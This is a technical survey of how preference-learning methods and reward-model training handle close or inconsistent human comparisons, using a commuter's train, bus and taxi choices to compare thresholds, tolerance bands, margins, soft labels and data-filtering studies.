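Some models that learn from human choices already contain parts of the procedure. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025) proposes fitting a neural network as a cost function to people's choices between possible decisions. People can also see a measured outcome for each decision, such as its cost or delay. Each answer has a slack variable, an adjustable allowance that lets the cost function disagree with occasional inconsistent judgements. An inconsistency threshold differs from slack because it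 depends on how close the options are, rather than on how badly an answer fits the cost function. It therefore also covers close comparisons in which the person happened to choose the option with the lower fitted cost.

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a method that searches for the best option by asking an expert to compare candidates. Its model includes a just-noticeable difference, which allows for the expert being indifferent when two candidates differ only slightly in utility.

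No published study appears to have fitted an explicit cost function to human judgements and then varied the minimum cost difference to find which works best. The thresholds of 1.5 to 2.9 noise scales, for tolerated reversal rates of 30% to 10%, therefore follow from the Bradley–Terry model, and there is no direct experimental evidence that they are the best thresholds.

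## Ways to treat comparisons below the threshold

An analyst who has set a threshold can leave out the answers below it, draw weaker conclusions from them, give them less weight, or ask different questions. The commuter's choice between the train and the bus shows how these methods differ. The cost difference is 1 euro, which is half the noise scale and far below the 4.1-euro threshold for a 20% reversal rate.

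Suppose the analyst knows the fares and travel times but not how much the commuter values a minute. The train costs 4 euros more than the bus and saves ten minutes. A commuter who never made mistakes would take the train if they valued a minute at more than 0.40 euros, and the bus if they valued it at less. The true value is 0.50 euros, but because of noise the commuter picks the bus 38% of the time.

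### Leaving close comparisons out

The simplest method is to estimate the cost difference for every comparison, drop those below the threshold and refit the preference model to the rest. The analyst would drop the comparison between the train and the bus, whichever one the commuter chose, and keep the comparison between the bus and the taxi. The study of chatbots with memory instead excluded answers based on the reported strength of preference.

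The analyst has to drop comparisons because the options are close, not because the answer looks wrong. If the commuter compared the train and the bus 100 times and the analyst removed only the 38 comparisons in which the commuter chose the bus, the commuter would appear to always choose the train.

The analyst should estimate closeness from other answers, as when setting the threshold. If the commuter answers 100 different comparisons five times each, and all of them are as close as the train and the bus, the five answers will agree by chance in about ten of them. An analyst who relied on those answers alone would mistake the ten for clear preferences and keep them in the data.

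### An "about equal" answer

Exclusion also throws away the information that the two options are close. The analyst can keep it by letting people say so. In Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, the setting is a robot that learns what people want by showing them two possible movements at a time. Their model adds an "about equal" answer and a minimum perceivable difference, δ. If *d* is the train's lead over the bus, and both *d* and δ are in noise scales, then

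P(train) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

P(bus) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))

and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The table uses δ = 1, the value in their simulations, which is 2 euros for the commuter.

| Comparison | Picks the better option | "About equal" | Picks the worse option | Correct share of stated preferences | Correct share if forced to choose |
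|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and bus | 38% | 44% | 18% | 67% | 62% |
| Bus and taxi | 92% | 6% | 1% | 99% | 97% |

An "about equal" answer moves the two estimated costs closer together, which is correct for the train and the bus. But allowing this answer makes the others only slightly more reliable. The commuter's stated preferences between the train and the bus are still wrong a third of the time.

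In simulations of four robot tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that the "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers. Part of that reduction is automatic, since some answers that would have been wrong become "about equal". The simulated users also followed the model above. Flanigan and Si also found a benefit in their simulations of reported indecision, which have the same limitation. When Bıyık and colleagues tested their robots with real people, they forced a choice every time, so they measured how easy the questions were but not whether an "about equal" button makes answers easier or more accurate.

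People also differ in how small a difference they can perceive, so Bıyık and colleagues describe a version that learns each person's δ along with their preferences.

### Tolerance bands

An analyst can also keep a stated preference but conclude less from it. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, a user who says that they prefer x to y gives the system only this constraint:

u(x) − u(y) > −e

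Here u is the user's utility and e is a tolerance. The user may value x less than y, but by less than e. Users can also say they are indifferent, which means the two utilities differ by at most e.

The result is a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. With a tolerance of 2 euros, an answer of "train" means that a minute is worth more than 0.20 euros, and an answer of "bus" means that it is worth less than 0.60. Both ranges contain the true value of 0.50. Without the tolerance, a mistaken answer of "bus" would put the value below 0.40, which excludes the true value. An answer of "indifferent" puts the value between 0.20 and 0.60, which narrows the range more than either of the other answers does.

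The system then recommends the option with the best worst case across the remaining range. The paper applies this method to policies for allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, where officials can choose between two policies more easily than they can describe all their priorities. In simulations, the method gave better worst-case recommendations than earlier methods did.

Whether this restricts mistakes to close comparisons, as the paper intends, depends on how large the tolerance is, and the method limits only the total across all answers. The paper suggests calculating this budget as

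budget = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2q − 1)

where K is the number of questions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each option's utility, q is the desired probability that the budget is large enough, and erf⁻¹ is a standard function for normal distributions. For the commuter, σ is about 2.6 euros. With ten questions and a q of 90%, the budget is about 15 euros. One answer could use almost all of it, so the range may still include preferences that contradict an answer by 14 euros. To restrict mistakes to close comparisons, the analyst would also have to cap the tolerance for each answer.

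Some methods allow large mistakes. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) studies systems that tell people how to reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a rejected job application. The system asks which of two changes a person would rather make, and learns from the answers how costly different changes are to them. It applies a small tolerance to every answer. To handle contradictions, it can also let a fixed share of the answers be wrong by any amount. With ten answers and a share of 10%, it keeps every set of costs that fits at least nine of the answers.

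This rule handles slips better. Suppose the commuter means to choose the bus over the taxi but clicks on the taxi. With a tolerance of 2 euros, that answer implies that a minute is worth more than 0.75 euros, which excludes the true value. If the rule allows one answer in ten to be wrong, the true value remains possible. However, the rule can just as easily treat a dependable answer about a large difference as wrong as it can an unreliable answer about a close pair. It also makes the calculation much harder, and Nguyen and colleagues note that leading commercial solvers do not support this type of problem.

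### Requiring a minimum gap

Ceberio and Kreinovich, in *A Modification of Backpropagation Enables Neural Networks to Learn Preferences*, start from the same fact as the tolerance band but reach the opposite conclusion. People may not notice a very small difference. So if someone prefers x to y, they reason, the difference must be large enough to notice:

f(x) − f(y) ≥ δ

Here f is the learned utility and δ is a positive threshold. The algorithm goes through the stated preferences one at a time. If a pair's gap in utility is below δ, the algorithm adjusts the model to widen the gap. It stops when further passes change little. The paper reports no experiment.

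The table shows what the analyst would conclude about the value of a minute with the tolerance and the required gap both set to 2 euros.

| Answer | No allowance | Tolerance band | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Train" | More than 0.40 | More than 0.20 | At least 0.60 |
| "Bus" | Less than 0.40 | Less than 0.60 | At most 0.20 |

The true value is 0.50, so the required gap rules it out whichever answer the commuter gives. The tolerance band never does.

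Which of the two rules is better depends on whether people had to choose. People who must pick an option will do so even if they see no difference, so their answer is not evidence of a noticeable gap and the tolerance band is safer. If they could have said "about equal" and did not, they probably noticed a difference, which supports a required gap. This support is limited because a third of the stated preferences between the train and the bus were wrong in the "about equal" model.

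Each paper's rule for interpreting answers better suits the other paper's type of question. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* treats a stated preference as weak evidence, even though users can say that they are indifferent. Ceberio and Kreinovich record every answer as a preference for one option or the other, but still treat it as proof of a noticeable gap between them.

Repeated answers do not correct a required gap. If the commuter picks the train 62 times and the bus 38 times, the train choices widen the estimated gap to 2 euros, and the bus choices then keep it from growing. A split of 51 to 49 would give the same estimate. The Bradley–Terry model would instead estimate about 1 euro from the first split and 0.08 euros from the second.

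### A dead zone above a safety limit

A minimum gap can still be useful when underestimating a cost is more dangerous than overestimating it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) train robots to complete tasks while keeping an average safety cost, for example from collisions, below a limit. The system is not given the costs or the limit, so it learns them from comparisons between recordings of the robot's behaviour and from labels marking each recording as safe or unsafe.

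The ordinary Bradley–Terry version treats an unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary recording exactly at the limit, and the model only has to put the unsafe recording's cost above the limit. The dead zone adds a margin δ, so training pushes that cost towards at least δ above the limit. The margin does not apply to safe labels or to ordinary comparisons between two recordings.

For the close pair, suppose the train's cost of 19 euros is the most the commuter will accept, and the commuter labels the bus "too expensive" 62% of the time. The ordinary model would correctly estimate that the bus exceeds the limit by 1 euro. With a dead zone of one noise scale, the estimate is about 2.3 euros, because the method is designed to exaggerate costs just above the limit.

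Li and colleagues argue that this corrects the ordinary model's underestimate of the average cost. The underestimate arises because one accident often leads to others, giving a few recordings extremely high costs. Their full method kept the average true cost below the limit in all six simulated robot tasks, while a method based on the ordinary model exceeded it in five. In a task where the robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, the limit was 20. The average cost was 18.5 with their method and 27.0 with the ordinary model, and task performance was nearly the same (23.4 against 24.3).

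These results do not isolate the effect of the dead zone because the method has other new parts, but a separate test on two tasks does. In that test, a δ of 0.1 helped only slightly, 1 worked best, and 2 made the robot too cautious. Li and colleagues assume that people's feedback contains no noise or inconsistency, so the dead zone is not a remedy for unreliable answers. With noisy labels, the dead zone would also exaggerate the cost of safe recordings that people sometimes mark as unsafe.

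### Weights and margins from strength labels

The methods so far either keep or drop each answer, or treat every stated preference alike. If annotators also report how strongly they prefer an option, the analyst can give close comparisons less influence without excluding them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI developers do this. All three change the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The ordinary loss is −ln σ(g), where g is the estimated reward gap in favour of the preferred option and σ(g) is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing it.

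- **Margin.** The loss becomes −ln σ(g − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, tried values from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better".
- **Scaling.** The loss is multiplied by a weight from 1 to 3, so the strongest preferences count three times as much as the weakest.
- **Soft labels.** The loss treats the answer as probably right instead of certainly right, with a probability from 65% for the weakest preferences to 95% for the strongest.

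The next table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap between the train and the bus when the model already has the correct gap of 1 euro (half the noise scale).

| Loss | Weakest label | Strongest label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Margin | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Scaling | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Soft label | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Soft labels are the only treatment that barely changes a gap that is already correct. If the commuter calls the train "negligibly better", a soft label of 65% widens the gap only to 0.62 noise scales, or 1.2 euros. The other losses keep widening it as long as the data contain no choices of the bus. In principle, soft labels therefore suit close comparisons best, but only if the probabilities match how often people would repeat their answers.

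Developers choose all these numbers by hand, but Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data. Their model divides the possible reward gaps into bands, one for each label, with "approximately equal" in the middle. It learns the boundaries between the bands together with the rewards. With three possible answers and boundaries equally far from zero, this is the same as the "about equal" model above, with δ as the boundary. Training needs a penalty on large boundaries, because otherwise it could keep reducing the loss by multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same factor.

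They trained three language models as reward models on two datasets with seven strength labels, and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with equal boundaries on both sides had the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations. In the other five, a hand-tuned loss or another version of their method did better. Learned boundaries are therefore a good default, but their advantage is not consistent.

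Their other results need some care:

- **Size of errors.** Compared with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, their method made 282 errors instead of 433 on one benchmark, and the average error shrank by 87%. The first result is meaningful. The second may partly reflect a smaller reward scale, since a model that gives all its rewards in smaller numbers also has smaller errors.
- **Predicting the label.** On 448 test comparisons, the method predicted the exact strength label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. (The paper also reports about 85% within one level on validation data.) When the researchers fitted boundaries to finished reward models instead, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Two of those three models predicted the exact label less often than random guessing among seven labels would, so they were a weak standard of comparison.
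- **Noise in the labels.** Shifting every label by one level hardly changed benchmark scores. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones did not reduce them either, and the model still learned something useful when half were random.

### Comparing preferences with each other

Strength labels have the same weakness as other ratings, because one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The commuter might say that they prefer the bus to the taxi more strongly than they prefer the train to the bus. The training loss then uses the estimated gap between the train and the bus as the margin for the gap between the bus and the taxi:

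loss = −ln σ(stronger gap − weaker gap)

Training changes only the stronger gap. Otherwise, it could reduce the loss by reversing the order of the train and the bus.

The close comparison thus serves as a reference point, and training widens its own gap only when it is paired with an even weaker preference. If an analyst pairs preferences at random, a preference stronger than 10% of the others will be the stronger one in about 10% of its pairs, so close comparisons get little weight. The analyst can instead pair every preference with the same number of weaker ones, so that close comparisons count as much as clear ones.

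Chittepu and colleagues tested both on a dataset in which language models had scored chatbot answers. They added the method to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured how often the trained model predicted the preferred answer and how often another reward model scored its answers above those of a chatbot trained with ordinary DPO.

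| Method | Correct predictions | Wins against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margins from the original scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Equal use of every preference | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Treating every preference equally gave much better predictions, mainly for close comparisons, but worse answers than random pairing. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted noisy weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. If they are right, an analyst who judges methods only by their accuracy on all comparisons could choose the wrong one.

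In a second test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, and the researchers discarded ties. With 5,000 preferences, random pairing again produced better answers than margins from the original scores, with win rates of 62.2% and 56.9% respectively. Predictions were about as accurate as with ordinary DPO. Neither experiment had people compare preferences, so it remains unclear whether they would find this easier than rating strength, or do it more consistently.

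*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar question to avoid unreliable answers. In its distinguishability query, a person sees two pairs of options, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then states a preference only for that pair. The commuter would say that the bus and the taxi are easier to tell apart, and then choose the bus. The analyst learns that the train and the bus are closer in cost without making the commuter choose between them.

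If the commuter always identifies the easier pair correctly, the stated preference is right 97% of the time, compared with an average of 80% if they answered both comparisons. But they have to look at two pairs to give one preference. Feng and colleagues report that in their experiments learning was faster, needed less data and was more user-friendly, especially in classical control tasks, where a system has to learn how strong preferences are as well as their order.

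### Choosing questions that people can answer

An analyst can avoid asking close comparisons instead of filtering the answers afterwards. Questions are usually chosen instead for how informative their answers are expected to be, as the robots' questions are in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022).

Informative questions can be very hard to answer, however. Suppose a robot knows only that a person wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would cut the range in half, but nobody could answer reliably. Nguyen and colleagues favour such questions. To save computing time, their system chooses its next question from pairs with nearly equal estimated costs, because it can already guess the answers to the others. This works well if people answer close comparisons correctly.

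Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty

The first term is how hard it is for the robot to predict the person's answer. The second is how uncertain that answer would still be if the robot knew the person's preferences exactly. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot cannot predict.

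Suppose the analyst thinks that a minute is worth either 0.30 or 0.50 euros to the commuter, with equal probability. The train is better at the higher value and the bus at the lower, but only by 1 euro in each case, so the commuter's answer provides 0.04 bits of information. If the analyst instead asks about a hypothetical faster train that saves 60 minutes for 24 euros more, the price per minute saved is still 0.40 euros, but the better option is now better by 6 euros, and the answer provides 0.72 bits, about 17 times as much. An older selection method, which does not subtract the person's uncertainty, would rate the two questions equally.

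That advantage depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a larger cost difference makes a choice easier. The two questions are equally hard by the measure in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, because the advantages and disadvantages grew in proportion, leaving the ratio at 0.11. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the person.

In two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, 15 people answered questions chosen by information gain and by an older method. Twelve people did the same with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said significantly less often that they could not tell the options apart when answering these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the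 system learned from them. This preference is indirect evidence of accuracy, because the participants' true preferences were unknown.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes the situation as well as the options. It makes several guesses about what the person wants, works out the best route for a robot under each guess, and shows the person the two routes whose comparison would be most informative. It also alters the surroundings, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, to make the differences between the guesses clearer.

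In a study, 25 participants each answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as a robot arm keeping the coffee it carries away from electronics, so that the researchers could check the learned preferences against a known answer.

| Median result | CRED | Random movements in random surroundings | Best current guess, with random variation |
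|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true rewards, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true rewards, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The differences in accuracy were statistically significant except the one between CRED and the random movements in the coffee task. In simulations of the delivery task, the random movements did at least as well as CRED, but with real people they did worse and were harder to compare. Simulated users can therefore make hard questions look more useful than they are. Because the participants were following instructions, the study does not show how well the method works when people decide for themselves what they want.

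### Asking the same question again

When a close comparison is too important to avoid, the analyst can repeat the question and combine the answers. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) describes a method for warehouse robots that allows repeated questions. A user draws rules on a map, such as areas to avoid, and then compares routes that break some of the rules to save time. The method assumes that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and updates its estimate of the user's preferences after each one. Wilde and colleagues prove that it eventually finds the user's best route, and in simulations it learned faster than an existing method.

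Close comparisons need many repetitions. Suppose an analyst has no initial opinion about the train and the bus and wants to be 95% sure which one the commuter prefers. If answers are right 62% of the time, one option has to be chosen six more times than the other, which takes about 22 answers on average. For the bus and the taxi, one answer is enough. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the analyst knows the accuracy for each pair. If the analyst assumed 90% accuracy for every comparison, a single answer about the train and the bus would seem to give 90% confidence.

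Often the analyst doesn't need that much precision. Wilde and colleagues treat all preferences that lead to the same best route as equivalent. For the three journeys, the bus is best if a minute is worth less than 0.40 euros, the train if between 0.40 and 1.30 euros, and the taxi if more. An analyst who only has to recommend a journey can stop asking questions once a minute's value clearly lies in one of these ranges.

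## What filtering does to the accuracy of learned preferences

To test a filter, researchers train one model on all the comparisons and another on those that pass the filter, then compare the two. In most published experiments of this kind, chatbots trained on filtered comparisons gave better answers. There is much less evidence that filtering helps a preference model predict what people choose. (Some harm labels flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, but their experiment does not show whether the new labels were more accurate.)

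### Dropping small gaps from human comparisons

Annotators usually answer each comparison only once. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue that this distorts the training loss, and more so for close comparisons. If the commuter picks the train over the bus once, the ordinary loss counts the train as the certain winner. An ideal loss would give the train a weight of 0.62 and the bus a weight of 0.38. When the person picks the better option, the two losses differ by

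error = (1 − p) × d/s

This is 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19 for the train and the bus, and 0.03 × 3.5 = 0.10 for the bus and the taxi. Repeating each question would reduce the error, but Lin and colleagues calculate that a comparison with p between 30% and 70% would need 28 to 97 answers. They conclude that training on comparisons with large and similar gaps is better.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, Lin and colleagues average the two factors in the formula separately, as if p did not depend on the gap. The error is zero when the options are equally good, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 noise scales and then shrinks, so the formula does not justify dropping the closest comparisons. Second, the errors cancel out over many answers, because the commuter sometimes picks the bus, which makes the loss wrong in the opposite direction.

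The experiments are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on about 120,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They calculated each comparison's Preference Difference, the absolute gap between the rewards the model gave the two answers, and dropped the comparisons with the smallest gaps. Because the gap is absolute, a comparison with a large gap stays in even if the annotator chose the answer with the lower reward.

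As a check on whether the score reflects reliability, the language model GPT-4 judged 512 of the comparisons 12 times each. In the fifth with the largest gaps, all 12 judgements agreed on more than half of the comparisons, and GPT-4 matched the annotators' choices on 83%. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, all 12 agreed on less than 40% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 matched the annotators on fewer than half.

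They then trained new reward models on the filtered data and used them to train chatbots. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a chatbot's answer to the one annotators had preferred in the test data. The last row is for a chatbot trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead.

| Chatbot | All comparisons | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
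| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The filtered figures are somewhat too high, because Lin and colleagues tried six shares from 40% to 90% and reported only the best result. With 512 test prompts, the five-point gain for the smallest chatbot could be due to chance. But the researchers chose the best random subset in the same way, and filtering beat it by 6 to 11 points in every row.

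On 1,000 unfiltered test comparisons, the reward models predicted the annotators' choices about equally well however much data the filter had removed. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a reward model gives to the annotator's choice, did rise. This figure depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by a large number would push it towards the model's actual accuracy without changing any of its predicted choices.

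Larger reward gaps may also explain part of the improvement in the chatbots. RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, so with larger gaps the penalty counts for less and training can change the chatbot more. Researchers could separate this effect from better learning by rescaling the unfiltered reward model's rewards to the same spread as the filtered model's before training the chatbot.

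Lin and colleagues also tried the reverse filter, keeping the comparisons with the smallest reward gaps, and the resulting reward models were less than 50% accurate, which is worse than random guessing. This may be because the first reward model had already learned from the same answers. If an annotator's choice went against the general pattern in the data, training would have pulled the two rewards together, so the small-gap group would contain unusually many such choices.

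### Checking the labels with people

Other filters remove comparisons because the label looks wrong, whether or not the options are close. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected answer at least as highly as the chosen one. Either the label or the reward model could be wrong in these cases.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained two reward models to check the labels. One learned from labels that people had verified, and the other from labels that language models had produced with human-verified examples as a guide. The filter kept the original label if both models ranked the answers in the same order, and flipped it otherwise. The researchers then measured how often people agreed with the resulting labels in random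 samples of kept and flipped pairs.

| Reward model used as the filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| New model, labels from language models | 78% | 79% |
| New model, human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

Most of the improvement came from better training data rather than from using two models. Combining the older models did not help, while the model trained on human-verified labels did nearly as well alone as the pair did. The table also shows that trusting an ordinary reward model to flip labels is risky, since people preferred the original label in about 40% of the cases where the older models flipped it.

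The filter also improved the reward models that the team trained next. After eight rounds of collecting and checking data, a model trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks. Filtering raised this to 79.0, and adding the flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, the score with filtering was only 74.2, and adding flipped pairs barely changed it (74.5).

In a separate test of the first round, filtering with language models alone added 0.1 points to the score, which Liu and colleagues say could be chance. Human checking added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 points when they also had written guidance for each comparison and tools such as a search engine. Helping annotators judge more carefully may therefore improve accuracy more than filtering out careless judgements.

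These results provide little evidence about an inconsistency threshold. The two-model filter uses only the order of the two rewards, not the size of the gap between them, and most of the labels it corrected came from machines. Flipping a person's answer to a close comparison is riskier, because the answer may result from ordinary noise.

### Removing difficult examples

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that difficult comparisons can make a chatbot worse. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and measured its loss on each comparison in the other half. They repeated this with other splits and averaged the results. The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both answers equally, and higher if its ranking contradicts the label. They then trained a model on the comparisons with the lowest losses.

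They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from AI feedback. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. The win rates are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| All comparisons | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| All, with suspect labels flipped | 15.4% | 19.1% |
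| All, with labels treated as 60% certain | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, keeping the easiest half raised the win rate from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult examples are mostly too hard for the model to learn, rather than mislabelled. In support, they found that the best share of a smaller dataset to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Flipping the labels didn't help, but this is weaker evidence. It counts against the labels being systematically reversed, but if many difficult examples are near-ties, their labels are close to random and neither label would teach the model much.

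A study published later the same year reached the opposite conclusion. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept only the 10% of comparisons that looked hardest. They subtracted the rejected answer's implicit reward from the chosen answer's and treated comparisons with smaller gaps as harder. An answer's implicit reward is higher the more preference training has raised a chatbot's probability of writing it. The smallest gaps include negative ones, where the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward.

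The selected 10% gave better results than the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. The tests covered reward models and DPO on four datasets, one of which, SHP, contains human preferences. Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small gaps are more useful for training because they change the model more. Under the ordinary loss, a label changes the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. The value of 1 − p is 0.5 for a tie and 0.03 for a pair as far apart as the bus and the taxi. However, a large change helps only if the label is right.

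Both studies use UltraFeedback and rank comparisons by almost the same quantity, but one drops the comparisons that the other keeps. The different models they used to measure the gap may explain this. Gao and colleagues used models trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss marks labels that do not fit the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a chatbot that had already finished preference training, so a small gap may mark something the chatbot had not yet learned. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

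### Large or small reward gaps

Developers often generate several answers to each prompt and can choose which two to compare. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this choice for image generators, using a reward model to score four images per prompt. Training on only the pair with the largest score gap worked best, followed by training on all six possible pairs, and then by training on only the pair with the smallest gap.

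However, a smaller gap sometimes works better than the largest possible one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 answers per prompt and compared pairs from different parts of the reward distribution. In most cases, the best pair combined an answer two standard deviations above the average reward with one two standard deviations below it. This beat pairing the highest-reward answer with the lowest. Pairs of good answers only one standard deviation apart did poorly, with a length-controlled win rate of 34.63% for Llama 3 8B. Even the weaker pairs, though, did not make a chatbot worse than it was before training.

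A strict minimum gap also leaves little data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required difference in ratings from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The preferred answers kept an average rating of about 6, while the average for the rejected ones fell from 3.70 to 0.92. Such pairs match good answers with very poor ones, so they give a model little training in telling a good answer from a slightly better one. The experiment did not include a run without a filter.

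Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. They noted that earlier studies had favoured large gaps according to a reward model and small gaps according to the chatbot being trained. These rules can give opposite verdicts on the same pair, so they combined them:

score = |gap in the reward model| − |gap in the chatbot|

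A pair scores highly if the reward model finds a clear difference that the chatbot has not learned. The score uses the absolute values of the two models' margins to guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the chatbot favoured the right one by 5.5. The score is the difference, 0.7, so the pair is unlikely to pass the filter.

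Keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest scores, rather than a random 40%, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one chatbot and 6.2 points for another. In a further test with newly generated data, 30,000 selected pairs outperformed the full dataset of about 60,000 by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 points on Arena-Hard.

Selecting only for large gaps in reward-model scores was less reliable. Huang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 prompts and then added 10,000 more. With DPO, the chatbot won 31.4% of its Arena-Hard comparisons when the extra pairs had large gaps and 35.0% when they were unselected. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, it won 32.6% with the large-gap pairs and 28.5% with the unselected ones. A language model had also rewritten the prompts for the large-gap pairs, so the two sets differed in more than selection.

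### Gaps relative to other differences

Two answers can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as length or tone. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore divide the reward gap by a measure of how different the answers are overall:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + q + 1)

Here *r* is the reward gap, σ(r) is the Bradley–Terry probability it implies, *e* is the number of word fragments one would have to change to turn one answer into the other, and *q* is the difference between the log-probabilities the chatbot gives the two answers. Suppose one pair has *r* = 0.04, *e* = 500 and *q* = 100, and a second has *r* = 0.03, *e* = 250 and *q* = 50. The second pair's DCRM is about 50% higher, even though its reward gap is smaller.

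DCRM resembles the ratio in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, which predicts how consistently people choose, but DCRM is meant to predict how much a chatbot learns.

Across chatbots trained on different datasets, the average DCRM of the data correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose pairs from existing sets of five answers per prompt. The table compares the resulting length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval with those from the usual method of picking the pair with the largest reward gap.

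| Chatbot | Source of the answers | Largest gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In all four cases, the pairs with the highest DCRM had smaller reward gaps on average, yet training on them worked at least as well. The method made no real difference when Llama 2 learned from its own answers, and the model's Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 16.7% to 16.1%. Huang and Goyal suspect that these answers were so alike that the usual method had already found nearly the best pairs.

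The reward gap still matters. Leaving it out of the formula and choosing the most similar answers gave Llama 2 a win rate of 14.8%, not much above the 12.6% it had before training.

### Simulated annotators with known error rates

In experiments with real annotators, nobody knows the true gap in quality between two answers. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) therefore treated the scores of an existing reward model as the truth. Its simulated annotators were more likely to choose the better answer when the gap was larger, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers varied the noise so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They tested each new reward model by having it pick the best of 500 answers and looking up the true score of its pick.

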